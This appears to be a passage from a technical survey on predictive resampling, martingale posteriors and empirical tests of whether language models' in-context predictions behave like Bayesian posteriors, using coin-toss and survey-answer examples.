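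The final value usually differs from one simulation to the next, but the current prediction is always the average of the possible final values. The halfway rule can only settle at 0 or 1, because anywhere else the next answer would still move it a long way, so its simulated futures all end in unanimity. After a single "yes" it predicts 0.75, which implies a 75% chance that everyone will eventually say "yes" and a 25% chance that everyone will eventually say "no". After the same answer, the +1/+2 rule gives a 2% chance that more than 99% of people would say "yes".

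Berti and colleagues showed that the share of "yes" answers settles at the same value as the prediction. They also showed that answers far enough along the sequence behave almost like an exchangeable sequence with a fixed share θ, so their order hardly matters. This holds trivially for the halfway rule, since reordering identical answers changes nothing.

Stationarity is the property such a sequence lacks, according to Fortini and Petrone. A sequence is stationary if a run of answers has the same probabilities wherever in the list it begins. Under the halfway rule, every person has a 50% chance of saying "yes" before we see any answers. But the first and second people agree with probability 75%, the second and third with 81%, and the third and fourth with 86%, so the rule describes a population that drifts into agreement. The result about the limit also helps little with a short list, where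 reordering the same four answers can move the prediction from 47% to 91%.

### Predictive resampling

If we could ask everyone in a population whether eating meat is wrong, we would know the share of "yes" answers exactly, with no need for a prior or a posterior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, conclude that statistical uncertainty comes from the missing observations. We can express this uncertainty by filling in the missing answers many times and seeing how much the share of "yes" answers varies.

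Fong and colleagues rely on a theorem that Doob published in 1949. A Bayesian can draw a value of θ directly from the posterior, or simulate an endless run of future observations, one at a time, and compute the posterior mean from the real and simulated data together. Under mild conditions, both procedures give values of θ with the same distribution. Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten observations from a bell curve whose true mean is 2. The posterior mean was 1.84. They repeatedly simulated 1,000 further observations, and each run settled at a different mean. The distribution of these final means closely matched the posterior from Bayes' rule.

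The simulation needs only a rule for predicting the next observation, so we can run it with a rule that has no explicit prior. This is *predictive resampling*. For yes/no answers it works as follows:

1. Start with the n real answers.
2. Compute the probability that the next answer is "yes".
3. Draw an answer with that probability and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has N answers, where N is much larger than n.
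5. Record the share of "yes" in the whole list.
6. Go back to the n real answers and repeat steps 2 to 5, perhaps 1,000 times.

The recorded shares approximate the *martingale posterior*, the distribution of long-run answers obtained by repeating predictive resampling many times. If the rule is exchangeable, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Here are the results for three rules after "yes, yes, no, yes":

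| Rule | Next answer is "yes" | Long-run share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| +1/+2 | 67% | Spread out, with 95% of runs between 28% and 95% |
| Bayesian who allows only θ = 0.4 or 0.8 | 69% | 80% in 73% of runs, 40% in the other 27% |
| Move halfway | 72% | 100% in 72% of runs, 0% in the other 28% |

The predictions for the next person are within five percentage points of each other, but the beliefs behind them are very different. Resampling also recovered the Bayesian's two candidate values of θ, which the 69% alone does not determine.

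Step 3 matters because each simulated answer has to affect the next prediction. If we drew 1,000 answers at a constant 69% without adding them to the list, nearly every run would give a share between 66% and 72%. We would wrongly conclude that four answers were enough to determine the share almost exactly.

In practice a simulation has to stop, but Fong and colleagues point out that stopping needn't make the result an approximation. If the question is about a town of 5,000 adults, stopping at 5,000 answers gives the right uncertainty about that town. For a larger population, the simulated answers should far outnumber the real ones.

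Fong and colleagues require that a rule's predictions converge in every simulation and that the final values average out to the current prediction, so that resampling adds uncertainty but no new information. The martingale property guarantees both. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the prior means giving up exchangeability and the usual coherence of Bayesian updating. This is a serious drawback for a rule like moving halfway, because two researchers with the same four answers in different orders would get quite different posteriors.

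### Why one prediction is not enough

Mittal and colleagues use two coins to show that a single prediction doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. We know that coin A is fair. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, and we think each is equally likely. The chance of heads on the next flip is 50% for both coins, but two flips of coin A match with probability 1/2, while two flips of coin B always match. Our uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for coin A and entirely epistemic for coin B. In predictive resampling, every long run for coin A gives about 50% heads, while half the runs for coin B give 100% and the other half give 0%.

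The difference affects which coin we should flip. Suppose we have ten flips, can choose a coin each time, and want as many heads as possible. With coin A alone, we expect five. If we flip coin B first, half the time it has two heads, so we keep flipping it and get ten. Otherwise it has two tails, so we switch to coin A and expect 4.5 heads from the remaining nine flips. The average is 7.25, but someone who looked only at the probability of heads on the next flip would see no reason to prefer either coin.

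For an exchangeable rule, two steps are enough to find the variance of the epistemic part, though not its shape. The variance is P(yes, yes) − P(yes)², which is 0 for coin A and 0.25 for coin B. For the Bayesian with two candidate values of θ, it is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04 before any answers, the same figure as earlier. This shortcut fails for martingales that aren't exchangeable. For the halfway rule, it gives 0.125 at the start, but the actual variance is 0.25 because the long-run share is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we doubt that a model is exchangeable, we should run the longer simulation.

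### Whether a near-martingale is good enough

Many useful prediction methods aren't exact martingales. One simple method predicts the next number from a bell curve centred on the average so far, as if that average were the true mean. The next observation will move the average a little, so the distribution for the observation after next is slightly wider than the distribution for the next one. After ten observations, the variance is larger by one part in 121.

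Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, show that deviations like this are harmless if they are small enough. At each step, they measure the largest gap, over all events, between an event's probability for the next observation and its probability for the one after. If the expected sum of these gaps over the infinite sequence is finite, the predictions still converge and the order of the observations still stops mattering in the limit. In the bell-curve example, the gaps shrink like 1/n², so their sum is finite. Fortini and Petrone had thought an extension beyond martingales was feasible, and *Limit theorems for almost conditionally identically distributed random variables* (2026) adds more limit theorems for this wider class.

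The condition is hard to verify for a model that we can only observe from outside, because no finite simulation can prove whether the total drift in its predictions is finite. Suppose the average simulated prediction rises by 0.01/n² at step n. The total rise is less than 0.02, and the theorem applies. If it rises by 0.01/n instead, the total has no finite limit and the theorem does not apply, but after 1,000 steps the average prediction has risen by only 0.075.

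With a near-martingale, the current prediction may also differ from the average over simulated futures. A model might give the next person a 69% chance of "yes" while the long-run shares of "yes" in its simulations average 66%, which leaves it unclear which number is its belief. Someone asking whether the model is coherent should count this gap as a defect. Battiston and Cappello are more interested in estimation, where statisticians often accept a small bias in return for accuracy. In one experiment, they simulated 100 data sets of 50 observations and measured how much of the true distribution fell inside each method's 95% bands. The median was 83% for a near-martingale method based on smoothing, 50% for an exact martingale, and 99% for a standard Bayesian model designed for such data. They add that some near-martingales seem less sensitive to the order of the data than exact ones, and so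 may be closer to exchangeable in that respect.

In *TabMGP*, Ng, Fong and colleagues (2026) apply predictive resampling to TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables of data, even though it appears to violate both the martingale property and Battiston and Cappello's weaker condition. In their view, any rule whose predictions converge defines a posterior, so they call the result a martingale posterior, while conceding that the name is something of a misnomer. They can't prove that TabPFN's predictions converge. Instead, they check that the estimates stop moving, which usually happens within 500 simulated steps, but this check would miss a slow enough drift.

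Ng and colleagues' main evidence is *coverage*, the proportion of repeated data sets in which a 95% region contains the true value. They tried 30 set-ups with 100 data sets each. The TabPFN regions reached 95% coverage in 22 set-ups, against 14 for a standard Bayesian method. The Bayesian bootstrap, which draws each new case at random from the cases so far, reached it in only 8, even though it is an exact martingale. TabPFN's worst result was 78%, on a simulated classification task. This is decent evidence that the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful intervals, at least for tabular data. They are more doubtful about language models, which are trained to predict text and whose predictions depend on the order of the examples.

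### Whether the intervals are calibrated

Calibrated 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated data sets. The martingale property can't ensure this, because it only relates a rule's predictions to each other. The halfway rule, like the Bayesian who allows only 0.4 and 0.8, gives no probability to a true share of 0.6.

More ordinary rules can fail too. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, trace the problem to a mismatch between how much the simulated futures vary, which determines the width of the interval, and how much the estimate would vary if we collected the real data again. The interval is calibrated only if the two match. They tested a rule whose predicted mean is an exact martingale but which simulates observations with half the variance of the real data. In theory its 95% intervals have 83% coverage, and in simulations they had between 77%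 and 86%.

They found similar coverage, 78.5%, for the nonzero coefficients in a regression with 200 coefficients, where the rule wrongly assumed that the size of the errors was constant. An ordinary Bayesian posterior with the same assumption had 78.7%. The low coverage therefore comes from the assumption rather than from resampling.

Fortini and Petrone point out that when the steps by which a rule revises its prediction shrink at the usual rate of about 1/n, their size determines the width of the interval. Small steps give a narrow interval, but the steps may be small because the rule has already learned a lot from the data or because it hardly learns at all. A rule that always predicts 60% has a martingale posterior concentrated entirely on 60%, and the simulation can't show whether that certainty is justified. Fortini and Petrone write that identifying rules that strike the right balance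 is an open problem.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called *bagging*. They create 50 new data sets by sampling from the real one with replacement and run 20 simulations from each, instead of starting all 1,000 simulations from the real data. The variation between the 50 data sets approximates the variation we would see if we collected the data again. The final spread includes both this and the variation from the simulated futures, so the intervals tend to be too wide. In the half-variance example, coverage rose to between 97% and 99.5%. In the regression it rose from 78.5% to 92.4%, but the intervals became almost four times as long. Where the original rule was already right, bagging doubles the variance.

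The guarantee also applies only to the value that the rule approaches as real data accumulate, which may differ from the true value. Suppose a language model's predictions on the meat question approach the share of "yes" answers among people who write online. Bagging would give a suitably wide interval for that share, but the interval could still miss the share among all adults.

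## Why training on prediction can produce a posterior

Nobody tells a language model to apply Bayes' rule, and its training text doesn't come with values of θ attached. There is still a short argument that its predictions should match a Bayesian's:

1. Each training sequence comes from a hidden source, and the sources themselves come from some distribution.
2. Average log loss is lowest for a predictor that gives the true probability of each next item, given everything before it.
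3. Training brings the network close to that minimum.
4. The prompt resembles the training sequences.
5. Therefore the network's output is close to a posterior predictive, and its prior is the distribution of sources in training.

If each source also gives its answers in no particular order, as in a shuffled poll, the predictions should be close to exchangeable. The claim about log loss is mathematical, but any of the claims about training, sources and prompts could be false.

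### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Suppose we train a network on answers from 10,000 towns to the question about meat. In half the towns 40% of people say "yes", and in the other half 80% do, but the network sees only each town's list of answers. On average, 512 of the 80% towns and 192 of the 40% towns will have lists that begin "yes, yes, no, yes". Among these 704 lists, the fifth answer is "yes" about 69% of the time. This matches the statistician's earlier prediction, because the posterior credence of 8/11 equals 512 out of 704.

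We can now check that 69% is also the prediction with the lowest loss. Let c be the answers so far, p the true probabilities for the next answer y, and q the network's probabilities. The expected loss is

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [ p(y | c) / q(y | c) ]

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the true distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and the network can't change it. The second is the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero only when q and p are equal. On the 704 lists, a prediction of 69% has an expected loss of 0.618. Predicting 75%, the share of "yes" in the list, gives 0.627, and predicting 80%, on the guess that the town is an 80% town, gives 0.652.

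Answers within a town are independent once we know θ, so the true probability p(y | c) is the posterior predictive. Its prior is the mix of towns in the training data. If nine in ten of those towns had been 40% towns, the best prediction after the same four answers would have been 49%.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a general version of this proof and note that it applies to any architecture. The proof identifies the best possible predictor, but it does not establish whether a particular network can represent that predictor or will learn it in training.

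### Two early versions of the argument

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their account of pretraining, every document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how its words follow one another. A language model has to infer the concept to predict the rest of the document. It can then infer the concept behind a prompt in the same way, such as one that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and ends with "Marie Curie was".

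Such a prompt differs from ordinary text because real biographies follow a person's nationality with their occupation, not another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the unnatural joins between examples can remove. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 3 on average, and each join reduces the odds by at most a factor of 2. The odds then grow by a factor of at least 1.5 per example and pass 3,000 to 1 after twenty examples. If a join could reduce the odds by a factor of 4, the theorem would give no guarantee.

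The theorem assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so it doesn't show whether training achieves that fit. It also concerns only which answer is most probable. A predictor that gave that answer a probability of 99% when the correct figure was 69% would still pick it every time.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the argument into a method for building Bayesian predictors. A researcher who wants a particular prior writes a program that draws a source from it and generates a data set from that source. The researcher then trains a network with log loss on many such data sets, showing it part of each and having it predict the rest. The trained network is called a *prior-data fitted network*. The researcher's program defines the hidden sources and their distribution, so they are no longer assumptions about the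 world.

Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, a standard model of unknown smooth curves for which the exact posterior predictive has a formula. The network's means and intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones, and got closer with more training. They then made the smoothness unknown too, which leaves no exact formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times as fast as either.

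The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, the predictor for data tables discussed earlier. Its training program generates tables from random causal graphs, a prior that conventional Bayesian methods could not handle, according to *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Ng, Fong and colleagues found that TabPFN appears to violate the martingale property. So the trained network may be only roughly coherent even when researchers control the whole data-generating process.

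### Pretraining as empirical Bayes

A statistician who has short lists of answers from 10,000 towns can estimate a prior from them instead of guessing one. In *empirical Bayes*, the statistician picks the prior that makes all the observed lists together most probable, then uses it to analyse each town. Ye and Namkoong point out that pretraining maximises the same quantity, the probability of the observed sequences. But pretraining adjusts the predictions directly, without specifying a prior. Ye, Yang and colleagues go further and call pretraining "precisely empirical Bayes" in *Pre-training and In-context Learning IS Bayesian Inference a la De Finetti*.

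Pretraining agrees with empirical Bayes if the data are exchangeable and the network has learned that they are. Otherwise the two can differ. A statistician using empirical Bayes on the towns considers only predictions that some prior over θ could produce, but a network can also learn to repeat the last answer or to expect alternation, and pretraining will favour such a rule whenever it fits the data better. Ye and Namkoong therefore treat exchangeability as a property that a model needs to have and that low loss does not guarantee.

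### Tests where the exact posterior is known

Nobody knows the correct posterior for a passage of ordinary text, so we can't check a network's predictions against it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore built "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial tasks in which the exact posterior can be computed and there are too many possible sources for a network to memorise.

One task uses a secret code that pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. After the network has seen four pairs, 16 outputs remain, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of 1/16. That distribution has an entropy of 4 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and every training sequence used a new one. A transformer with 2.67 million weights learned to match the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average.

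In a harder task, the source moves at random between five hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the observed symbol. A Bayesian has to update a credence over the states after every symbol. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average error of 0.000075 bits at that length and 0.029 bits at 50 symbols. The error grew smoothly with length, which suggests that the network had learned an updating procedure that also works on longer sequences.

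Agarwal and colleagues also compared four types of network of roughly similar size. The transformer in this comparison had a larger error on the hidden-state task than their earlier one because they had tuned only the earlier one for that task.

| Network | Secret code: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recalling stored pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
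| Mamba (updates a running summary, with content-dependent rules) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM (an older network with a running summary) | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

All four networks were trained on log loss, so log loss alone doesn't produce a posterior. The secret code is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network can get the right answer by spreading its probability evenly over the unused outputs. The hidden states require more than that, and on them the LSTM did no better than the feedforward network.

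Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, report a test closer to the survey example. They trained one small transformer on tosses of coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. They trained another on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, for which the exact Bayesian predictor is the +1/+2 rule. They gave both networks the same tosses from 20% and 80% coins. The first network should do better, because its prior rules out every other bias. Over 256 predictions, its total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second network's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors. This is the most direct evidence that the distribution of sources in training becomes the network's prior.

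More complicated sources need larger networks. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each symbol stood for a pair of items that changed independently, and the pairing was different in every sequence. They measured the extra loss per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the source exactly. After 1,024 symbols, this was 0.038 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor. It was about 0.14 for two-layer transformers, slightly worse than for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs, and 0.040 for eight-layer transformers with more training. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise found that a transformer matched the Bayesian predictor less closely as the number of dimensions and types of source grew.

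### Recognising the type of source

Anyone reading a list of answers about meat also has to judge whether it is a shuffled poll, a conversation in which people copy each other, a debate with alternating sides, or some other kind of list. Statisticians call this *model selection*. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested it in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, using functions on the numbers 0 to 15. Half the functions were rotations, which add the same amount to every input and wrap around after 15. The others were arbitrary one-to-one mappings. A Bayesian's credence that the function is a rotation is 50% after one input-output pair, 94% after two pairs that fit the same rotation, and 99.5% after three.

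A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this well, with average errors of 0.04 in its implied credence and 0.12 bits in its entropy. It failed when Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with new symbols in every sequence, even though each sequence began by giving the order of the symbols. The entropy error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network more than a hundred times larger only reduced it to 1.17 bits. When the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meaning throughout training, the entropy error was 0.009 bits.

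Some structures were too hard even with ordinary numbers. When the special functions multiplied the input by one number and then added another, the error was 1.11 bits for the small transformer and 1.12 for one nine times its size. Other functions were easy under any labelling, such as those that swap the symbols in pairs, for which the error was about 0.01 bits. (Five older commercial models, which Dalal and colleagues could measure only roughly, had errors of 0.55 to 1.07 bits on this last task.)

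The exact Bayesian predictor has the lowest possible loss on all of these tasks, so the failures must come from training or from the network. Dalal and colleagues didn't try all their training methods on the multiply-and-add functions, and a better method might succeed. Still, a network can match the Bayesian predictor almost perfectly on one kind of structure and fail on another that looks only slightly harder to us.

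### When training covers few sources

The derivation from log loss assumes an unlimited supply of new towns, but training data are finite. If the data covered only 64 towns, the predictor with the lowest training loss would treat those 64 values of θ as the only possible ones and would do badly in a town with a different share.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct regression problems in training while keeping the total number of sequences fixed. With up to about 64 problems, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian whose prior included only those problems. It solved them optimally but couldn't solve new ones. With many more problems, it stopped matching that Bayesian and began to solve new ones too. For a small transformer, the change came at roughly 2,900 problems,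 beyond which its learning curves resembled those of a network trained on an unlimited variety.

More recent results for few sources are consistent with the earlier ones. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that transformers trained on data from only 2, 5 or 10 randomly generated priors gave estimates very close to those of an exact Bayesian who knew those priors.

In the title of Raventós and colleagues' paper, "non-Bayesian" means non-Bayesian relative to the exact list of training problems. A network that has seen thousands of towns and makes sensible predictions for a new one has departed from its training distribution in a useful way, and it may be close to a Bayesian with a smoother prior. But we can't infer a network's prior from its training data alone, because the prior also depends on how the network generalises between the sources it has seen.

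### When the prompt comes from a different source

Feder and Urbanke also gave trained transformers sequences from outside the training distribution. In one test, they scrambled the labels of the symbols, which removed the structure the network had learned to rely on. They calculated that the extra loss of a Bayesian with the training prior would approach 2.237 bits per symbol as the sequence got longer. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian's extra loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. In another test, they replaced the source partway through the sequence. The transformer adapted as slowly as a Bayesian who assumes that sources never change.

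The transformers therefore still behaved as Bayesian theory predicts, but with a prior that was wrong for the data. How much a wrong prior hurts predictions depends on whether it includes something close to the truth. Ye and Namkoong prove that if an exchangeable model's prior gives some weight to the source that best approximates the true one, the model's average loss approaches that source's loss as the prompt grows. In a town where 60% say "yes", the +1/+2 rule will eventually have almost no extra loss, while the statistician who allows only 0.4 and 0.8 will keep incurring an extra loss of 0.08 per answer.

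### Building exchangeability into the network

If order shouldn't matter, we could try to design a network that ignores it. An ordinary transformer attaches a position label to each token, so it can easily learn to treat the first answer differently from the fourth. Ye and Namkoong tried several remedies on a simple regression problem. They shuffled the training data, penalised the network when its prediction for the next observation differed from its prediction for the one after, and built a transformer without position labels in which each token holds a complete data point.

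The redesigned transformer did best. With only 0.2 million weights, it far outperformed a version of GPT-2 with 9 million on sequences longer than those in training. Its simulated posteriors were good in small problems but not in larger ones. After training on sequences of eight observations, the KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.083 with one input variable and 6.2 with eight. Training on sequences of 128 observations reduced these figures to 0.023 and 0.19.

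Mittal and colleagues, who proved that designs of this kind do not guarantee exchangeability, also doubt their practical value. On noisy samples from random smooth curves, they compared an order-ignoring transformer with a standard one, which processes each data point using only earlier ones. The two performed about equally well at the lengths used in training. On longer sequences, the standard design was about 10% better, and it needed up to 20% less training. Doubling the length of a simulation multiplies the standard design's computation by about four and the order-ignoring design's by about eight.

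The two papers used different baselines, which may explain part of the disagreement. Just removing the position labels improved Ye and Namkoong's GPT-2 a good deal, so the labels may have caused much of its poor performance. Neither paper tested these designs on ordinary language, where a model needs word order to understand a sentence.

### Why web text strains the argument

The tests that support the argument used artificial sources, which differ from web text in several ways. The transformers in Feder and Urbanke's experiments had at most 26 million weights.

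In much web text, such as comment threads, the order carries information. A perfect predictor of such text would still be coherent, because all its predictions would come from one joint distribution. However, its latent variable would cover the kind of page as well as the opinions of the people on it.

A single document can mix sources. A news article may quote a farmer, a vegan campaigner and a philosopher, so no single θ governs all its answers. The same article may also appear on many sites. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to break down when training sequences are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, a case in which "there is no informed Bayes to imitate".

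Long lists of answers to one moral question are probably rare in web text too, and pretraining does little to correct errors on rare prompts. Suppose one prediction in a million involves such a list, and the model assigns a probability of 95% where it should assign 60%. The KL divergence on those predictions is large, at 0.56, but it adds less than one millionth to the average loss. Xie and colleagues found something similar in experiments with artificial documents, where larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

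Finally, most people use models that have had further training with rewards, and this can destroy coherence even if pretraining achieved it. Suppose a pretrained model follows the +1/+2 rule, and developers then give a fixed reward for answering "yes", with the usual penalty for straying from the pretrained model. For every prompt, the best compromise multiplies the pretrained odds of "yes" by the same constant. If the constant is 2, the probability of "yes" before any answers rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After one "yes" it rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and after one "no" from 1/3 to 1/2. The tuned model now gives the first person a 67% chance of saying "yes", but its average prediction for the second person is

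2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.70

The tuned model has lost the martingale property, so no prior over θ could produce its predictions.

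## Tests of order invariance and belief drift in pretrained models

In 2024 Falck and colleagues tested whether language models' predictions have the martingale property. They found violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Later researchers have mostly argued about how much those violations matter.

The tests used artificial data, so the correct predictions were known. In the first task, a model was given a list of 0s and 1s from a coin that gave 1 with probability 30%, 50% or 70%. In the second, it was given numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. In the third, it was given patient records for an invented disease. Half the patients had a fever, and the diagnosis was positive for 70% of those with a fever and 30% of those without. Every prompt stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, so their order should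 not have affected the model's predictions.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so current models may give different results.

### Three checks on simulated answers

For the coins, each model was given 20, 50 or 100 real tosses and then simulated further tosses, either half or twice as many as it had been given. Falck and colleagues repeated this 200 times and computed three statistics.

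The first statistic is the share of 1s in the first half of the simulated tosses minus the share in the second half. Under the martingale property, it should be zero apart from chance. The second compares each toss with the next one and with one several places later. A pair of 1s should be equally common in both cases. This detects a model that tends to repeat the last result, even if the overall share of 1s stays level. The third is the spread of the share of 1s across runs, which reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty. It should shrink as the real data grow, halving each time the number of real tosses quadruples. For this statistic they kept the real tosses in a fixed order, so that order effects wouldn't add to the spread, and for the other two they shuffled them before each run.

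Most models passed the first two checks on the short runs, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common on the long runs. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B simulated 1,000 tosses after 100 real ones, the share of 1s kept rising. If the tosses were survey answers, the population would appear to be steadily changing its mind, even though the models had received no new answers.

The passes on short runs are weaker evidence than they look. With 50 real tosses and 200 runs of 25, chance alone can move the difference between the two halves by about 3 percentage points either way. With runs of 100, chance can move it by about 1.4 points. If the share of 1s rose by 0.05 percentage points with every simulated toss, the two halves would differ by about 0.6 points on the short runs, which the check would miss, and by 2.5 points on the long runs, which it would usually detect.

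Long runs also give a model more chances to depart from the task. If the chance is 1% at each step, 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs will contain a departure. Falck and colleagues thought it unfair to reject the Bayesian hypothesis for this reason alone, so they kept most runs short and removed outlying ones before computing the first two statistics. A few runs that departed from the task are therefore unlikely to explain the drift.

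The other tasks were harder. For a normal distribution with mean −1, 100 observed values and 50 simulated ones, only GPT-3.5 passed. But its simulated values had a variance of only 0.71, which is too low for a Bayesian who accepted the prompt, because the prompt gave a variance of 1 and uncertainty about the mean can only increase it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

The spread across runs shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations, and its spread was too wide when it had more. An unusual prior is not a good explanation for this, because a Bayesian with a strong prior near the true value would be confident early on and stay confident as the data grew.

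GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. This fits the earlier example in which a reward for "yes" broke the martingale property, but two models from one developer are weak evidence. After Falck and colleagues further trained the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some checks.

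The first check would also work on the question about meat, because it doesn't require a correct answer or a known prior. We could give a model 50 shuffled survey answers, have it simulate 100 more, and see whether the share of "yes" drifts. A clear drift would show that the model's predictions don't come from any fixed posterior over the population's share. The absence of drift would show much less, since a model that always predicts 60% regardless of the survey answers wouldn't drift either.

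### Giving more weight to recent answers

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using several open models from 2023 and 2024. Before seeing any tosses, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt made little difference to base models, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Example tosses had a much larger effect. Three noticeably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias.

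They then looked at how predictions changed from toss to toss. The rule that fitted best keeps one running total for heads and another for tails. Before adding each new toss, it multiplies both totals by a number γ between 0 and 1. The probability of heads is the heads total divided by the sum of the two. If γ is 1 and both totals start at 1, this is the +1/+2 rule. If γ is lower, each toss counts for less as it gets older, and the prediction is effectively based on about 1/(1 − γ) tosses.

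| Model | γ, base model | Memory in tosses | γ, instruction-tuned | Memory in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3 | 0.91 | 11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2 | 0.31 | 1 |

With γ = 0.5 and both totals starting at 1, this is exactly the halfway rule discussed earlier. The tuned Llama's γ of 0.47 is very close to 0.5. With γ = 0.47, the probability that "yes" comes next is 45% after "yes, yes, yes, no" and 92% after "no, yes, yes, yes". With the base model's γ of 0.88, the probabilities are 65% and 72%.

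The rule has the martingale property for every value of γ, so a model that followed it exactly would have passed the first two of Falck and colleagues' checks despite depending heavily on order. But with γ below 1, its uncertainty would stop shrinking once the list was longer than the model's memory. This forgetting could explain why the spread shrank too slowly in some models.

However, Gupta and colleagues estimated γ on lists of 100 tosses in which the chance of heads dropped from 75% to 25% after the first 50. Giving less weight to old tosses makes sense when the coin changes, and the prompts didn't say that it was fixed. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors, not faulty updating. That is fair if we compare the models with a Bayesian who expects the coin to change, but this explanation doesn't show how the models would treat a shuffled poll.

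Gupta and colleagues found that size made little difference to how well the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, used the tosses. The largest model was often worse than smaller ones. They could not apply their method to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because it needs token probabilities, which were unavailable to them.

One way to avoid the problem of order is to put the counts in the prompt. In one *BayesBench* (2026) format, the coin tosses arrive one at a time in a conversation, and the last message gives the totals for heads and tails. A model can then ignore the order by using the totals. This may be the most practical solution for a survey, but good results in this format wouldn't show that a model can correctly summarise a list of answers by itself.

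### The cost of using one order

A model whose predictions depend on order may still predict well. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure order dependence by how much it adds to the log loss. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, which is the same for every order, and let q be the model's prediction for one particular order. Write q̄ for the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

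average of KL(b ‖ q) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

The left-hand side is the expected extra loss from a randomly chosen order. The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions. J is the loss added by relying on a single order, and it is zero only if the order does not affect the prediction.

Suppose the correct probability of "yes" is 2/3, and a model predicts 60% for half the orders and 80% for the rest. The extra loss is 0.014 bits at 60% and 0.070 bits at 80%, an average of 0.042. Averaging the predictions gives 70%, which has an extra loss of only 0.004 bits. The difference, 0.038 bits, is J, so almost all the extra loss comes from using one order at a time.

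Chlon and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights on lists of 0s and 1s. The Bayesian reference was a version of the +1/+2 rule that adds a half to each count instead of one. After 256 observations, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four possible symbols instead of two, it was 0.039 and 0.022. (These figures include a small adjustment that mixes 1% of evenly spread probability into each prediction, so that no symbol has a probability near zero.)

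Averaging over orders reduced the gap on yes/no data to about 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger. These figures use the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others, but they suggest that most of the extra loss came from the models' sensitivity to order.

The models did worse when they had to learn a relationship between numbers. After 25 pairs of numbers that roughly followed a straight line, the smaller model's extra loss was 0.39 bits, and after 100 pairs it was still 0.13. The larger model was no better after 100 pairs.

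A low loss alone doesn't show that a model is doing anything Bayesian, so Chlon and colleagues compared the order-averaged predictions with a simple frequency rule, which sets the probability of "yes" to the share of "yes" observations so far. After a single "yes", this rule gives the next "yes" a probability of 100%. After four observations, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian reference than to the frequency rule by about 0.13 to 0.15 bits. After 256 observations, the Bayesian reference and the frequency rule were nearly identical, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

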